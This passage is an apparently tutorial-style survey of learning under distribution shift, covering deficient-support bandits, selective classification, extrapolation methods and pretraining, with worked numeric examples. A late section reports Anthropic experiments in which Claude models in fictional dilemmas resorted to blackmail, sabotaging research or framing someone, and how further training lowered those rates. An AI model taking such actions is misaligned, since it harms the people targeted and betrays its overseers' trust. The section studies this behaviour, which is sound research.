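A music service records each visitor's details, the song it recommends and whether the visitor plays it. If the catalogue is large, the logging policy may give most songs no chance of being shown to a particular visitor. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims study such logs in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*. Their *support divergence* is the average probability that a target policy places on actions that the logging policy never chooses for the same visitor. This is the uncovered share, measured over pairs of visitors and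 actions.

The usual estimate weights each recorded reward by the target policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's, so it leaves out all reward from untried actions. Developers often go further and search a large set of policies for the one with the highest estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this search can fail however much data there is. For any set of policies that includes the logging policy, some pattern of rewards allows the search to return a policy that is worse than the best one by at least

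(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × (largest support divergence in the set).

The proof gives every tried action the lowest reward and every untried action the highest. The estimate counts the reward of untried actions as zero, so the search can choose the logging policy and miss all the better ones. As printed, the proof works only when no reward is negative. When no reward is positive, swapping the two rewards produces the same loss.

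In the paper's example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy averages −0.1, and a bad one averages −0.7. The search may return the bad policy if that policy's support divergence is at least 0.6. The invented split below shows how this can happen.

| | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on tried actions | 100% | 40% |
| Average reward from tried actions | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Average reward from untried actions | (none) | −1 |
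| True average reward | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Weighted estimate | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The bad policy's estimate is 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.1, which ties with the good policy's. If the bad policy instead put 70% of its probability on untried actions with a reward of −1, and its tried actions had a reward of 0, its true average would still be −0.7 but its estimate would be 0. The search would then select the bad policy, and more data would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

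### Forbidding, imputing or limiting untried actions

The most direct remedy is to forbid untried actions. For each visitor, the developer sets the probability of these actions to zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which makes the support divergence zero and the weighted estimate unbiased. But the new policy can then never recommend the best song for a visitor if the old policy would not have recommended it to them, even if similar visitors loved it. Forbidding actions also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to run the old policy for every new visitor to find out what it would have allowed. After several rounds of retraining, it has to run all the earlier policies too.

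Alternatively, the developer can fill in a reward for each untried action. *Pessimistic imputation* uses the lowest possible reward. Filling in −1 changes the bad policy's estimate to −0.1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.7, which is correct here because its untried actions do have a reward of −1. Logging policies often avoid actions because they perform poorly, so pessimism is a sensible default. When the lowest reward is zero, pessimistic imputation gives the same result as the plain weighted estimate. The developer can also fill in predictions from a regression model, but any error in the predictions for untried actions then directly affects the estimate.

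Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to limit the support divergence, the total probability that a policy places on untried actions, without forbidding any particular action. The average weight makes this practical because its expected value is one minus the support divergence. That expected value is 1 for the good policy and 0.4 for the bad one. The only recorded probabilities the developer needs to calculate the average weight are those of the actions the old policy chose.

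The developer can enforce the limit by adding a constant k to every reward before weighting. The quantity to maximise becomes

(weighted estimate) + k × (average weight).

The good policy now scores −0.1 + k and the bad one −0.1 + 0.4k, so any positive k breaks the tie in favor of the good policy. A larger k imposes a stricter limit. However, a sample average is only an approximation, and the paper's guarantee for it is conservative. If the rarest tried action has a probability of 1% and the developer allows a margin of 0.05, the guarantee requires about 7.4 million records for 95% confidence for a single policy.

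### Tests on photographs and credit-card records

Sachdeva and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets converted into logs. In CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, an action was a guess at the class, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. In a set of credit-card records, they used 20 features to describe each case and the other eight as the rewards of eight possible actions. They set any logging probability below 1% to zero and made the logging policies increasingly predictable, so more and more actions went untried.

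Plain weighting got worse on both datasets as the share of untried actions grew. It also did much worse when the researchers shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, because the zero it assigns to untried actions changed from the worst possible reward to the best. Limiting the probability of untried actions still worked well with the shifted rewards.

Forbidding untried actions gave poor results and improved least with more data. The researchers suspect that it often ruled out the best action. Filling in rewards from a regression model usually beat pessimistic imputation. But when the researchers trained the model on fewer and fewer input features, every method that relied on it became much less accurate. The limit on untried actions was unaffected because it uses no such model.

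The limit still worked when most of the actions were missing from the logs. With the best choice of k, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.4% when 43% of actions were untried and 85.2% when 81% were. Choosing k by pessimistic imputation lowered the second figure to 83.5%. A method that fills in the missing rewards with the estimated reward of the least-tried actions gave 84.7%. On the credit-card data, the average reward was 0.793 with no untried actions and 0.759 with 80% untried, compared with 0.71 for the original logging policy.

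These tests suit a cautious method. Each photograph has one correct class and nine wrong ones, and the logging policy left out the classes it rated least likely, so most untried actions were wrong. A music service whose old policy never recommended an entire genre might lose more by avoiding untried actions.

### Classifiers that can decline

A *selective classifier* can refuse an input instead of labelling it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that refusals allow guarantees for any pair of training and deployment distributions, even if the two do not overlap at all. The learner receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs. For a chosen tolerance ε, two conditions must hold with high probability:

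- The classifier accepts and mislabels at most a share ε of deployment inputs.
- It refuses at most a share ε of new inputs from the training distribution.

The second condition limits refusals on training inputs, even though the customer cares about deployment, because no fixed limit on deployment refusals is possible. If every deployment input were unlike the training data, the classifier might have to refuse them all. The condition still limits refusals on deployment inputs that the training data covers. Refused inputs with an importance weight of at most W make up at most W × ε of all deployment inputs. With ε = 1%, refused day and dusk images would make up at most 1.5% of the customer's images, and the classifier might also refuse the 30% taken at night.

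The guarantee needs a stronger assumption than covariate shift. The correct labelling rule must belong to a class of rules that the developer specifies in advance, and the class must have a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight-line boundaries in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

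1. Find a rule h in the class that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment inputs still accepted.
3. Refuse every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such rule is left.

The correct rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong about accepted inputs that made up more than a share ε of all deployment inputs, the search could still find the correct rule and would not have stopped. The algorithm never refuses a training input, so it seldom refuses new inputs of the same kind. If the class contained the labelling rules of both world A and world B, Rejectron would refuse the night road images, because the two rules agree by day and at dusk but disagree at night.

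In the four-square experiment, Rejectron's decisions depend heavily on the assumed class of boundaries. If the developer assumes a straight boundary, lines that fit the training points on the left nearly coincide on the right, so Rejectron accepts almost everything. In the checkerboard version, that assumption is false, and the classifier confidently mislabels half the grid.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples from each distribution, the theorem limits refusals to about 10% and errors to about 20%. With 10 million from each, the limits fall to just over 1% and 2%. Halving the limits takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning without noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the fourfold rate in general. Noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best rule in the class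 has an error of 2% on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and refusals will both be below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters, then tested them on a mixture that was half uppercase. A second classifier, trained to distinguish training images from test images, decided what to refuse. At a suitable threshold, it refused few lowercase letters, and the error on accepted letters was low. It also worked on a test set full of near-copies of images that the letter classifier had mislabeled. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to refuse without seeing any test images, handled the uppercase letters well but failed on the near-copies.

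Rejectron has to find the best-fitting rule in a class even when the labels are noisy, which can take impractically long for quite simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduces this requirement. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by predicted label. Within each part, it trains classifiers to pick out deployment inputs while almost never flagging a training input, and it refuses to label any input they flag. This needs only a learner that can cope with noise in one direction. Kalai and Kanade prove that a weaker learner would not be enough, because any algorithm that meets the two conditions can be turned into a learner of this kind. They also give evidence that the task is harder than ordinary noise-free learning, even for rules as simple as "label 1 if all of these features are present".

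### Certifying or rejecting a whole test set

In *Testable learning with distribution shift*, the learner either accepts the whole deployment sample and returns a classifier with a guarantee on its error, or rejects the whole sample. It must accept if the training and deployment distributions are identical, but it may reject a harmless change, such as the absence of snow. If it rejected the road images because some were taken at night, the customer would have no classifier for day and dusk either.

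One kind of test multiplies products of features by the classifier's predictions, averages the results over each sample, and rejects if any average differs between the two samples by more than a small tolerance. Such tests can be fast if the training distribution has a convenient form, such as a bell curve, and they require no assumptions about the deployment distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth S-shaped activations, it gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a further condition on their tails.

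Some such assumption about the training distribution appears to be necessary. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that when the training distribution can be anything, certifying whole samples is as hard as refusing individual inputs. They start with an algorithm that can only accept or reject a whole sample. If it rejects the deployment sample, it distinguishes that sample from a training sample. They then replace training inputs with deployment inputs one at a time to obtain a classifier that identifies the source of a single input slightly better than chance.

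Klivans and colleagues combine many such weak classifiers to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the original algorithm accepts and supplies a classifier, and in others nearly all the inputs come from one source. The combined classifier refuses inputs in regions where almost all the inputs come from deployment, as with night images. The known obstacles to selective classification therefore also apply to whole-sample certification, even for straight-line boundaries. Klivans and colleagues also show that these obstacles disappear for straight-line boundaries if, before seeing the deployment sample, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.

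The results so far usually require that some rule in the class fit the labels exactly. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) drops this requirement. Let λ be the lowest sum of training and deployment errors that any one rule in the class can achieve. Earlier guarantees limited the deployment error to λ plus the lowest training error in the class plus ε. The 2026 paper lowers this limit to λ + ε. If one rule is best on both distributions, with errors of 5% in training and 10% in deployment, the limit falls from 20% + ε to 15% + ε.

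The new method requires that, on deployment inputs, the classifier's disagreement with each rule in the class be at most that rule's training error plus ε. A developer can check this without deployment labels. But λ depends on those labels and generally cannot be estimated without them. In the four-square experiment, λ is zero for straight lines when the pattern repeats and large when the colours form a checkerboard, even though the available data are the same in both cases. The guarantee for an accepted sample therefore includes an unknown term, λ, unless the developer assumes that some rule in the class fits both distributions well.

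### What happens to the excluded inputs

The inputs that a classifier refuses may matter most. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that was trained on lung scans from before 2019 and may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. Refusing those scans is better than labeling them normal, and a cluster of refusals might alert doctors to a new disease, but the patients still need a diagnosis.

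Refusals can also fall mainly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial systems that guess gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because of the faces used in training. They advise against using their own method in such cases, and would rather developers collect more diverse data, even at greater expense, or not use machine learning at all. They warn that the option of refusing could give designers an excuse not to collect representative data.

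For the road images, if the model refuses every night frame, something else has to handle 30% of the customer's images, and its error rate replaces e in 0.05 + 0.3e. If human reviewers mislabel 3% of night frames, the overall error is 5.9%. If nobody reviews them and the car continues as though the road were clear, the error at night equals the share of night frames that contain a pedestrian. If that share were 20%, the overall error would be 11%, and every night error would be a missed pedestrian.

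## Extrapolating with a model

If nobody can review the night images, the developer could predict the night error by fitting a curve to the daytime and dusk error rates. This is *extrapolation*, or prediction for inputs outside the training data. It gives a single number instead of the interval the bounds gave, and that number depends on the curve chosen.

A straight line through a risk of 5% at a light level of 0.9 (day) and 10% at 0.3 (dusk) gives 11.7% at 0.1 (night). The deployment risk would then be 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.117 = 8.5%. Other curves through the same two points can give different estimates.

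| Error curve | Night error | Deployment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the light level | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Parabola that is flat at 0.9 | 13.9% | 9.2% |
| Straight line in the logarithm of the light level | 15% | 9.5% |
| Straight line down to 0.2, then guessing | 50% | 20% |

Labelled images at a light level of 0.6 would help the developer choose between the line, the parabola and the logarithmic curve, which predict error rates of 7.5%, 6.25% and 6.85% there. But these images would not show whether the camera fails at light levels below 0.2.

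### When a correct model replaces common support

If the average outcome is a + bx at every input x, then the averages at any two different inputs determine a and b, and so the average everywhere else. With d features, d + 1 inputs are enough, as long as they don't all lie on one hyperplane. This holds even if every deployment input lies outside the training support. The weights are also unnecessary, in line with Shimodaira's result that equal weights are best for a correctly specified model.

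Sampling error grows with distance from the training data. If 500 training inputs are at 0 and 500 at 1, and the noise in each outcome has standard deviation σ, the fitted line's standard error is about 0.03σ at 0.5, 0.1σ at 2 and 0.6σ at 10. These figures assume that the true relationship is linear, so they don't include the error that arises if it is curved.

Every type of model extrapolates in some way, whether or not the user chose it for that reason. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, illustrate this with a cubic curve and training inputs between −2 and 2. Outside that range, a linear model continues in a straight line and a random forest predicts a constant. Neural networks fit the training data almost perfectly, but their predictions beyond it go in arbitrary directions. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*,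 attribute this to the networks' flexibility. Neural networks build in almost no assumptions about how the data arose, which helps between data points but leaves predictions arbitrary where there is no data.

### A sine wave and a polynomial

The first five nonzero terms of the Taylor series for sin x form a polynomial of degree 9 that stays within 0.007 of sin x between −π and π. At 3π, where sin x is 0, the polynomial is about 796.

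In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained each model on one of the two curves between −π and π, without noise, and tested it between π and 3π. They report the average error as a percentage of the true curve's average size, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 100%.

| Training curve | Model | Error in training range | Error outside, if the sine is true | Error outside, if the polynomial is true |
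|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Neural network given x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| Sine | Neural network given sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Polynomial | Neural network given x | 0.6% | 154.3% | 100.5% |
| Polynomial | Sparse polynomial regression | 0.0% | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

The two networks trained on the sine fit it equally well, but their errors outside the training range differ by a factor of about 520. An input x and the input x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, so the network given those features gets no new feature values between π and 3π. This helps only if the true curve repeats. The comparison also favors that network because one of its inputs is sin x, the function it is trained to fit.

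Pretrained models behaved similarly. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables, had an error of 226.2% on the sine when given x and 0.1% when given columns of sines and cosines, with the same weights. TimesFM, which forecasts time series, continued both the sine and the polynomial training curves as near-sine waves, with errors against the sine of 8.9% and 9.5%. The assumption that curves repeat apparently came from its pretraining.

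Without noise, a difference of 0.007 is enough to tell the curves apart. With noise it may not be. If the curves differ by a root-mean-square amount ε in the training range, and n outcomes have noise of standard deviation σ, Aguilar and colleagues prove that no method can identify the right curve in both cases with probability above

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ε is about 0.00145. With 1,000 points and σ = 0.1 the limit is about 59%, and reaching 95% takes at least 51,000 points. Such a sample would settle the choice between these two curves, but other curves match the sine exactly up to π and leave it afterwards, as with the bumps in McCormick's construction.

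Ordinary cross-validation tests models on random held-out points within the training range, where the candidates make nearly the same predictions. In 300 trials with data from a sine, it chose the sine and cosine features over polynomials and plain x 81.3% of the time, while holding out a strip at the edge of the range chose them every time. The road-image developer could similarly fit a curve to the brighter images and test it on those taken at dusk, but this test would miss a camera failure that occurs only below a brightness of 0.2.

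Outside toy problems, the right form for a model often comes from knowledge of the subject. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from its star to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 known planets within half the Earth-Sun distance of their stars, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493 and had an error of 3.8%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%, so taking logarithms was not enough without also assuming a linear relationship.

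A nearly correct assumption can fit the training data better than the correct one. In another experiment with repeating functions, features with a frequency 10% too low halved the error inside the training range and raised it about thirtyfold outside it.

### Weights that extrapolate

Linear regression is also a weighting method, which seems to contradict the claim that weights cannot replace missing data. Take one outcome y₀ at input 0 and another, y₁, at input 1. The line through them predicts, at input 2,

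y₀ + 2(y₁ − y₀) = −1 · y₀ + 2 · y₁.

The weights are −1 and 2. They add up to 1, and the weighted average of the inputs is −1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, which is the target. Non-negative weights that add up to 1 can only produce averages between 0 and 1.

The weights −1 and 2 come from assuming that the outcome follows a straight line. If it follows x² instead, the prediction is 2 and the true value is 4. The weights do not estimate a density ratio, which is never negative and would be zero at both training inputs if every deployment input were 2.

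Negative weights are a useful warning, but an extrapolation can also have only positive weights. The straight-line prediction for night is 4/3 of the dusk error minus 1/3 of the day error. Redistributing night's 30% share on that basis lowers day's share from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises dusk's from 0.3 to 0.7. Each day image then has a weight of 0.375 and each dusk image a weight of 3.5. These weights are positive and average 1, as importance weights do under common support. They give the same 8.5% as the line, and the developer can't tell from them that 30% of deployment is missing from the training data.

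Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, let the analyst choose how much negative weight to allow. Their analysis starts from a property of linear functions that are zero at the origin. For such a function μ, −μ(x) = μ(−x), so a negative weight on a point is equivalent to a positive weight on its mirror image. If μ is not linear, this replacement causes an error. Suppose μ can change by at most a · dᵅ over a distance d. The total error is then at most the sum of

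- the error of the weighted average after mirroring,
- the weighted noise, and
- 2a times the sum of |wᵢ| · ‖xᵢ‖ᵅ over the points with negative weights.

Arbour and colleagues describe the result as a "bias-bias-variance" trade-off. One bias comes from failing to match the target's features and the other from wrongly assuming linearity. To balance them, they choose the weights that minimise

(mismatch in features)² + λ · (sum of squared weights) + γ · (penalty on negative weights).

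When γ = 0, this is ridge regression, a version of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients. A very large γ forces the weights to be non-negative, as in ordinary weighting.

The penalty multiplies each negative weight by the point's distance from the origin, so it depends on where the analyst puts the origin. In the example with inputs 0 and 1, the negative weight is on the input 0, so the penalty is zero however large γ is. If the outcome is x², the whole error of 2 appears in the first term of the bound, even though the features match exactly. The penalty would also be zero for the road-image weights of 0.375 and 3.5, because both are positive.

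In simulations with ten training points and a target outside the region they span, the best penalty depended on the true curve. The smallest penalty gave the lowest error when the outcome was linear. When the outcome contained squares and products of the inputs, a little extrapolation reduced the error, but a lot increased it.

The method's main use may be to show how much an answer depends on linearity. Arbour and colleagues used it with data from a trial of 1,271 people that compared methadone with buprenorphine for opioid addiction. They estimated the effect on relapse among Hispanic women who had used amphetamines and benzodiazepines, whom the trial underrepresented. With almost no penalty, the estimates matched linear regression. As the penalty grew, the weighted trial participants resembled the target group less and the estimates moved towards zero. For some values of λ, the estimates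 changed from favouring methadone to favouring buprenorphine. Arbour and colleagues advise caution about any estimate for these women.

### What pretraining changes

Many developers start from a *pretrained* model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset, and *fine-tune* it on their own examples. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) tested when this helps. The models are now old, but the test is directly relevant to extrapolation because it separates inputs that resemble the training data from inputs that do not.

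They begin with a theorem about logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features. Suppose the training inputs all lie in a subspace, for example because one feature is always zero, and suppose the training loss has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then ends at

(a part inside the subspace that the data fix) + (the part of the starting weights outside it).

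Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of training inputs to the model's weights, so the weights change only within the subspace those inputs span. If no day or dusk image contains headlight glare, the weight on glare keeps its starting value. Pretraining can therefore change predictions only for images with glare.

A subspace is much larger than the training support. An input twice as bright as any training image may lie in the same subspace, in which case the fitted model's prediction for it doesn't depend on the starting weights. The prediction may still be wrong, since the theorem doesn't assume the logistic model is correct.

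Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real networks using *effective robustness*. For networks trained from scratch, accuracy on ordinary test images tends to predict accuracy on changed ones. Effective robustness is how far a network's accuracy on the changed images exceeds what this trend predicts.

One experiment used four modified versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In two versions, the test images had no kinds of input that were missing from the training data. One of these had a colour tint that correlated with the label in training but not in testing, and the other changed how often each class appeared. In the remaining two versions, the test images had unfamiliar tints or were upside down. Pretrained networks had close to zero effective robustness on the first two versions and a substantial amount on the other two.

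For natural changes, they trained a classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from two other collections, ImageNet Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and cartoons). They used it to split each collection into images that could pass for ImageNet photographs and images that could not. In both collections, the benefit across 55 pretrained networks was much larger on the images that could not pass.

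On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, by contrast, none of the 55 networks exceeded the trend by more than 1.80 percentage points, although the largest had a billion parameters and learned from two billion captioned images. The gain was small even on the photographs that the classifier marked as unlike ImageNet. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that V2 is simply harder, so extrapolation was never the main problem. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. The result also shows that a classifier can recognise an image as different without that difference causing errors. Later networks could exceed the 1.80 points.

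Pretraining and rebalancing can fix different errors. In a test on satellite images, the training images came from 2002–2012 and the test images from 2016–2017, and some regions had few training examples. Pretraining corrected one set of errors, and refitting the last layer on data balanced across regions corrected a largely separate set. Doing both corrected most of the errors in both sets.

### Noise that reaches past the data

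Shen and Meinshausen's method, *engression*, extrapolates from the spread of the outcomes as well as their average. It assumes that noise is added to the input, Y = g(X + η), rather than to the output, Y = g(X) + η, as in the usual regression model. Its guarantee requires g to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

Suppose the training inputs run from 0 to 2, g is increasing, and the noise has a median of zero. The method can then see past 2 as follows:

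1. At each input x, the median outcome is g(x) and the 90th percentile is g(x + q), where q is the 90th percentile of the noise.
2. Within the training range, the 90th percentile at x = 1 turns out to equal the median at x = 1.5, so q is 0.5.
3. The 90th percentile at x = 2 must therefore be g(2.5), although no training input was above 2.

Higher percentiles give information about g further beyond x = 2. Wider noise does too, although noise usually makes a curve harder to estimate. If the noise is instead added to the output of g, the 90th percentile at x = 2 is g(2) + q, where q is the 90th percentile of the noise, and it gives no information about g beyond 2.

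Engression trains a neural network that takes x and a random number and produces a simulated outcome. The loss is the average distance between real and simulated outcomes, minus half the average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same x. The expected loss is lowest when the simulated distribution matches the real one.

The extrapolation fails if the curve turns back beyond the data. Shen and Meinshausen show that, for quadratic models, engression defaults to a straight line if the noise assumption is wrong. This is safer than the arbitrary predictions of ordinary regression, but it is still wrong if the curve bends. The guarantee also excludes yes-or-no labels, such as the developer's pedestrian labels, because a strictly increasing function of continuous noise cannot produce them.

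### Labels that ignore what has changed

Covariate shift allows the label to depend on anything in the image. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds the assumption that a reversible function produces each image from two hidden variables, c and s. The first, c, determines the label and takes only values that also occur in training. The second, s, covers things like lighting or background and may take new values, but has no effect on the label. The task is to recover c from an image with an unfamiliar s.

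How far s may move depends on how much of the image it affects. If it can change every pixel, as nightfall does, Kong and colleagues require c to take finitely many values and s to satisfy

distance of s from the training support ≤ G / (2J).

G is the smallest gap, at the edge of the training support, between images with the correct c and images with any other c. J is the fastest rate at which images change as the hidden variables change. If the gap is 10 units and images change by at most 2 units per step of s, the model can extrapolate 2.5 steps. Beyond that, images of different kinds may become hard to tell apart, as when a camera has moved so far around a cat that the cat's back could be mistaken for another animal's.

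If s affects only a few pixels, it can move any distance. A cow on the moon is still recognisable if the cow's pixels have not changed. But the untouched pixels must be enough to determine c. Damage to the top stroke of a handwritten 7 can make it look like a 1, even if it affects very few pixels. This version also requires an object's pixels to depend on one another, so that a model can identify which ones are untouched.

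The simulations support the approach more strongly than the distance limit. With two classes and 50 trials per setting, the method was right in 69% to 78% of trials when s affected everything, compared with 45% to 59% for a model trained only on the source data. Accuracy did not clearly fall with distance, but the standard error with 50 trials is about 6 points, so the simulations might not have detected a moderate fall.

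Kong and colleagues also tested a practical version on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. They took a method that adapts a network to each test image by reconstructing hidden patches, and added a step that makes the network's predictions more confident. The average of the accuracies listed for each corruption rose from 43.3% to 47.7%, though the paper prints the first average as 45.92%. More confident predictions help only if the network ends up favoring the right class, and accuracy fell for three kinds of blur, by about 10 points for motion and zoom blur.

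### Interventions tried one at a time

Laboratories often test drugs separately and want to predict what a combination will do. Every combination is then outside the training data, even if each individual dose is in it. Suppose the average response is 1 with no drug, 2 with drug A and 3 with drug B. The combination gives 4 if the effects add and 6 if they multiply. The average responses to single drugs are consistent with both predictions.

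Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, use the noise to decide, as engression does. If the effects multiply and the noise enters before the curve, a drug that doubles the typical response also doubles its spread. If the effects add and the noise enters afterwards, the spread stays the same. The model is

Y = (a separate effect for each drug) + (one or more curves applied to a weighted sum of doses plus noise).

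Šola and colleagues prove that single-drug data identify this model, and therefore the response to every combination of doses within the ranges tested for each drug separately. The proof requires that the sum of the curves be strictly monotone in the noise, that each curve depend on at least two drugs, and that no two curves involve the same set of drugs.

The model can fail when an interaction does not show up in the single-drug data, such as when drug A blocks the enzyme that breaks down drug B. Like the original engression software, the neural-network version does not enforce all of the theorem's assumptions. It usually includes just one interaction curve, and it is hard to tell from single-drug data alone whether that choice matters.

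### Very smooth functions

A *holomorphic* function equals its power series around every point, so its exact values on a small interval determine it on the whole connected region where it is holomorphic. In principle, this allows extrapolation without any overlap between training and deployment inputs, but small errors can grow very quickly. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 can reach 512 at 1.25, so an error of 0.001 inside the interval could grow to about 0.5 at that point.

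Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that extrapolation can be stable for some functions of very many variables. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in each variable, and test inputs may come from anywhere in a larger box. The theorem needs no density ratio, and every test input may lie outside the training support. With m training examples and no noise, the worst error in the box shrinks in proportion to

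(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p),

where p is between 0 and 1. At p = 1/2 it shrinks almost in proportion to 1/m. A smaller p gives a faster rate but requires a smoother function or a smaller box.

The proof assumes that the function depends less and less on the later variables and is smoother in them, so the box can extend further in those directions, sometimes without limit. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". With few variables, accuracy inside the training range improves exponentially with more data. Keeping that rate outside the range makes the result exponentially sensitive to errors, and avoiding this sensitivity makes the improvement much slower.

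The assumption that the function is holomorphic suits many problems in physics and engineering, where researchers have proved that the solutions of certain equations are holomorphic in their parameters. In experiments on the weight of an aircraft wing and on fluid flow, the error outside the training distribution fell as the training data grew, though more slowly than the error inside it. A function with a sudden jump is not holomorphic, so the theorem would not cover a camera whose error jumps when the light falls below 0.2.

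### Alignment training in language models

Unlike the developer working with road images, developers of language models usually cannot name the situations missing from their training data, because the text is too large and varied. Checking whether a prompt appears word for word in the training text is of little use, because hardly any long prompt does. Developers can, however, train a model on one kind of situation and measure its behaviour in another.

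Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this with their own Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it then took such an action. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

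| Further training | Tokens | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, in similar dilemmas | 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, so these conversations differ from the test far more than the refusals do. Training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data. The resulting model also did best on overall misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment.

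Training on similar dilemmas carried over less well. It reduced misaligned behaviour on the test it resembled but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

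Among these datasets, the content of the answers predicted success better than the resemblance between training and test situations did. The unfamiliar setting of the advice conversations does not explain their success. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. They believe the rewritten answers teach the reasons for acting well, which apply in both settings.

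Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also improved behavior in test scenarios they didn't demonstrate, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations produced a smaller improvement, even though the tools were useless for the task.

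All of these results come from scenarios that researchers chose to test, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. The original training text may also have contained stories much like the test dilemmas, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was extrapolation in the strict sense.

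Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents. This resembles the logistic-regression theorem, in which the starting weights determine whatever the data do not, although fine-tuning a language model can change any of its weights.

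## Collecting data where it is missing

The road-image developer has used bounds and fitted curves instead of labels that would often be cheap to buy. The customer's cameras already take night images, so someone only has to mark which ones contain a pedestrian.

### What a hundred night labels are worth

Suppose the developer picks 100 of the customer's night images at random and has them labelled. The standard error of the night error rate e is then √(e(1 − e)/100), which reaches its maximum of 0.05 when e is 50%. Night makes up 30% of deployment, so the new labels add at most 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 to the standard error of the deployment risk. Without these labels, the risk could lie anywhere in an interval 0.30 wide.

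If the classifier gets 20 of the 100 night images wrong, the estimated risk is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11%. Sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points from the night images and about 0.7 from the 1,000 older images, which combine to 1.4. The 95% interval runs from about 8.3% to 13.7%.

A million more day images would cut the standard error of the error rate on day images from about 0.8 percentage points to 0.02, but the risk could still be anywhere from 5% to 35%.

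The older images are still useful. If the developer discarded them and labelled 100 random deployment images of every kind, the standard error would be about 3.1 points, more than twice as large. The estimate is more precise if the weighted day and dusk images cover their 70% of deployment and the developer labels only new night images. Those night images have to be a random sample of the customer's. A hundred consecutive frames from one drive show the same street and the same few pedestrians, so they give far less information than a hundred frames chosen at random.

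### Generalized importance weighting

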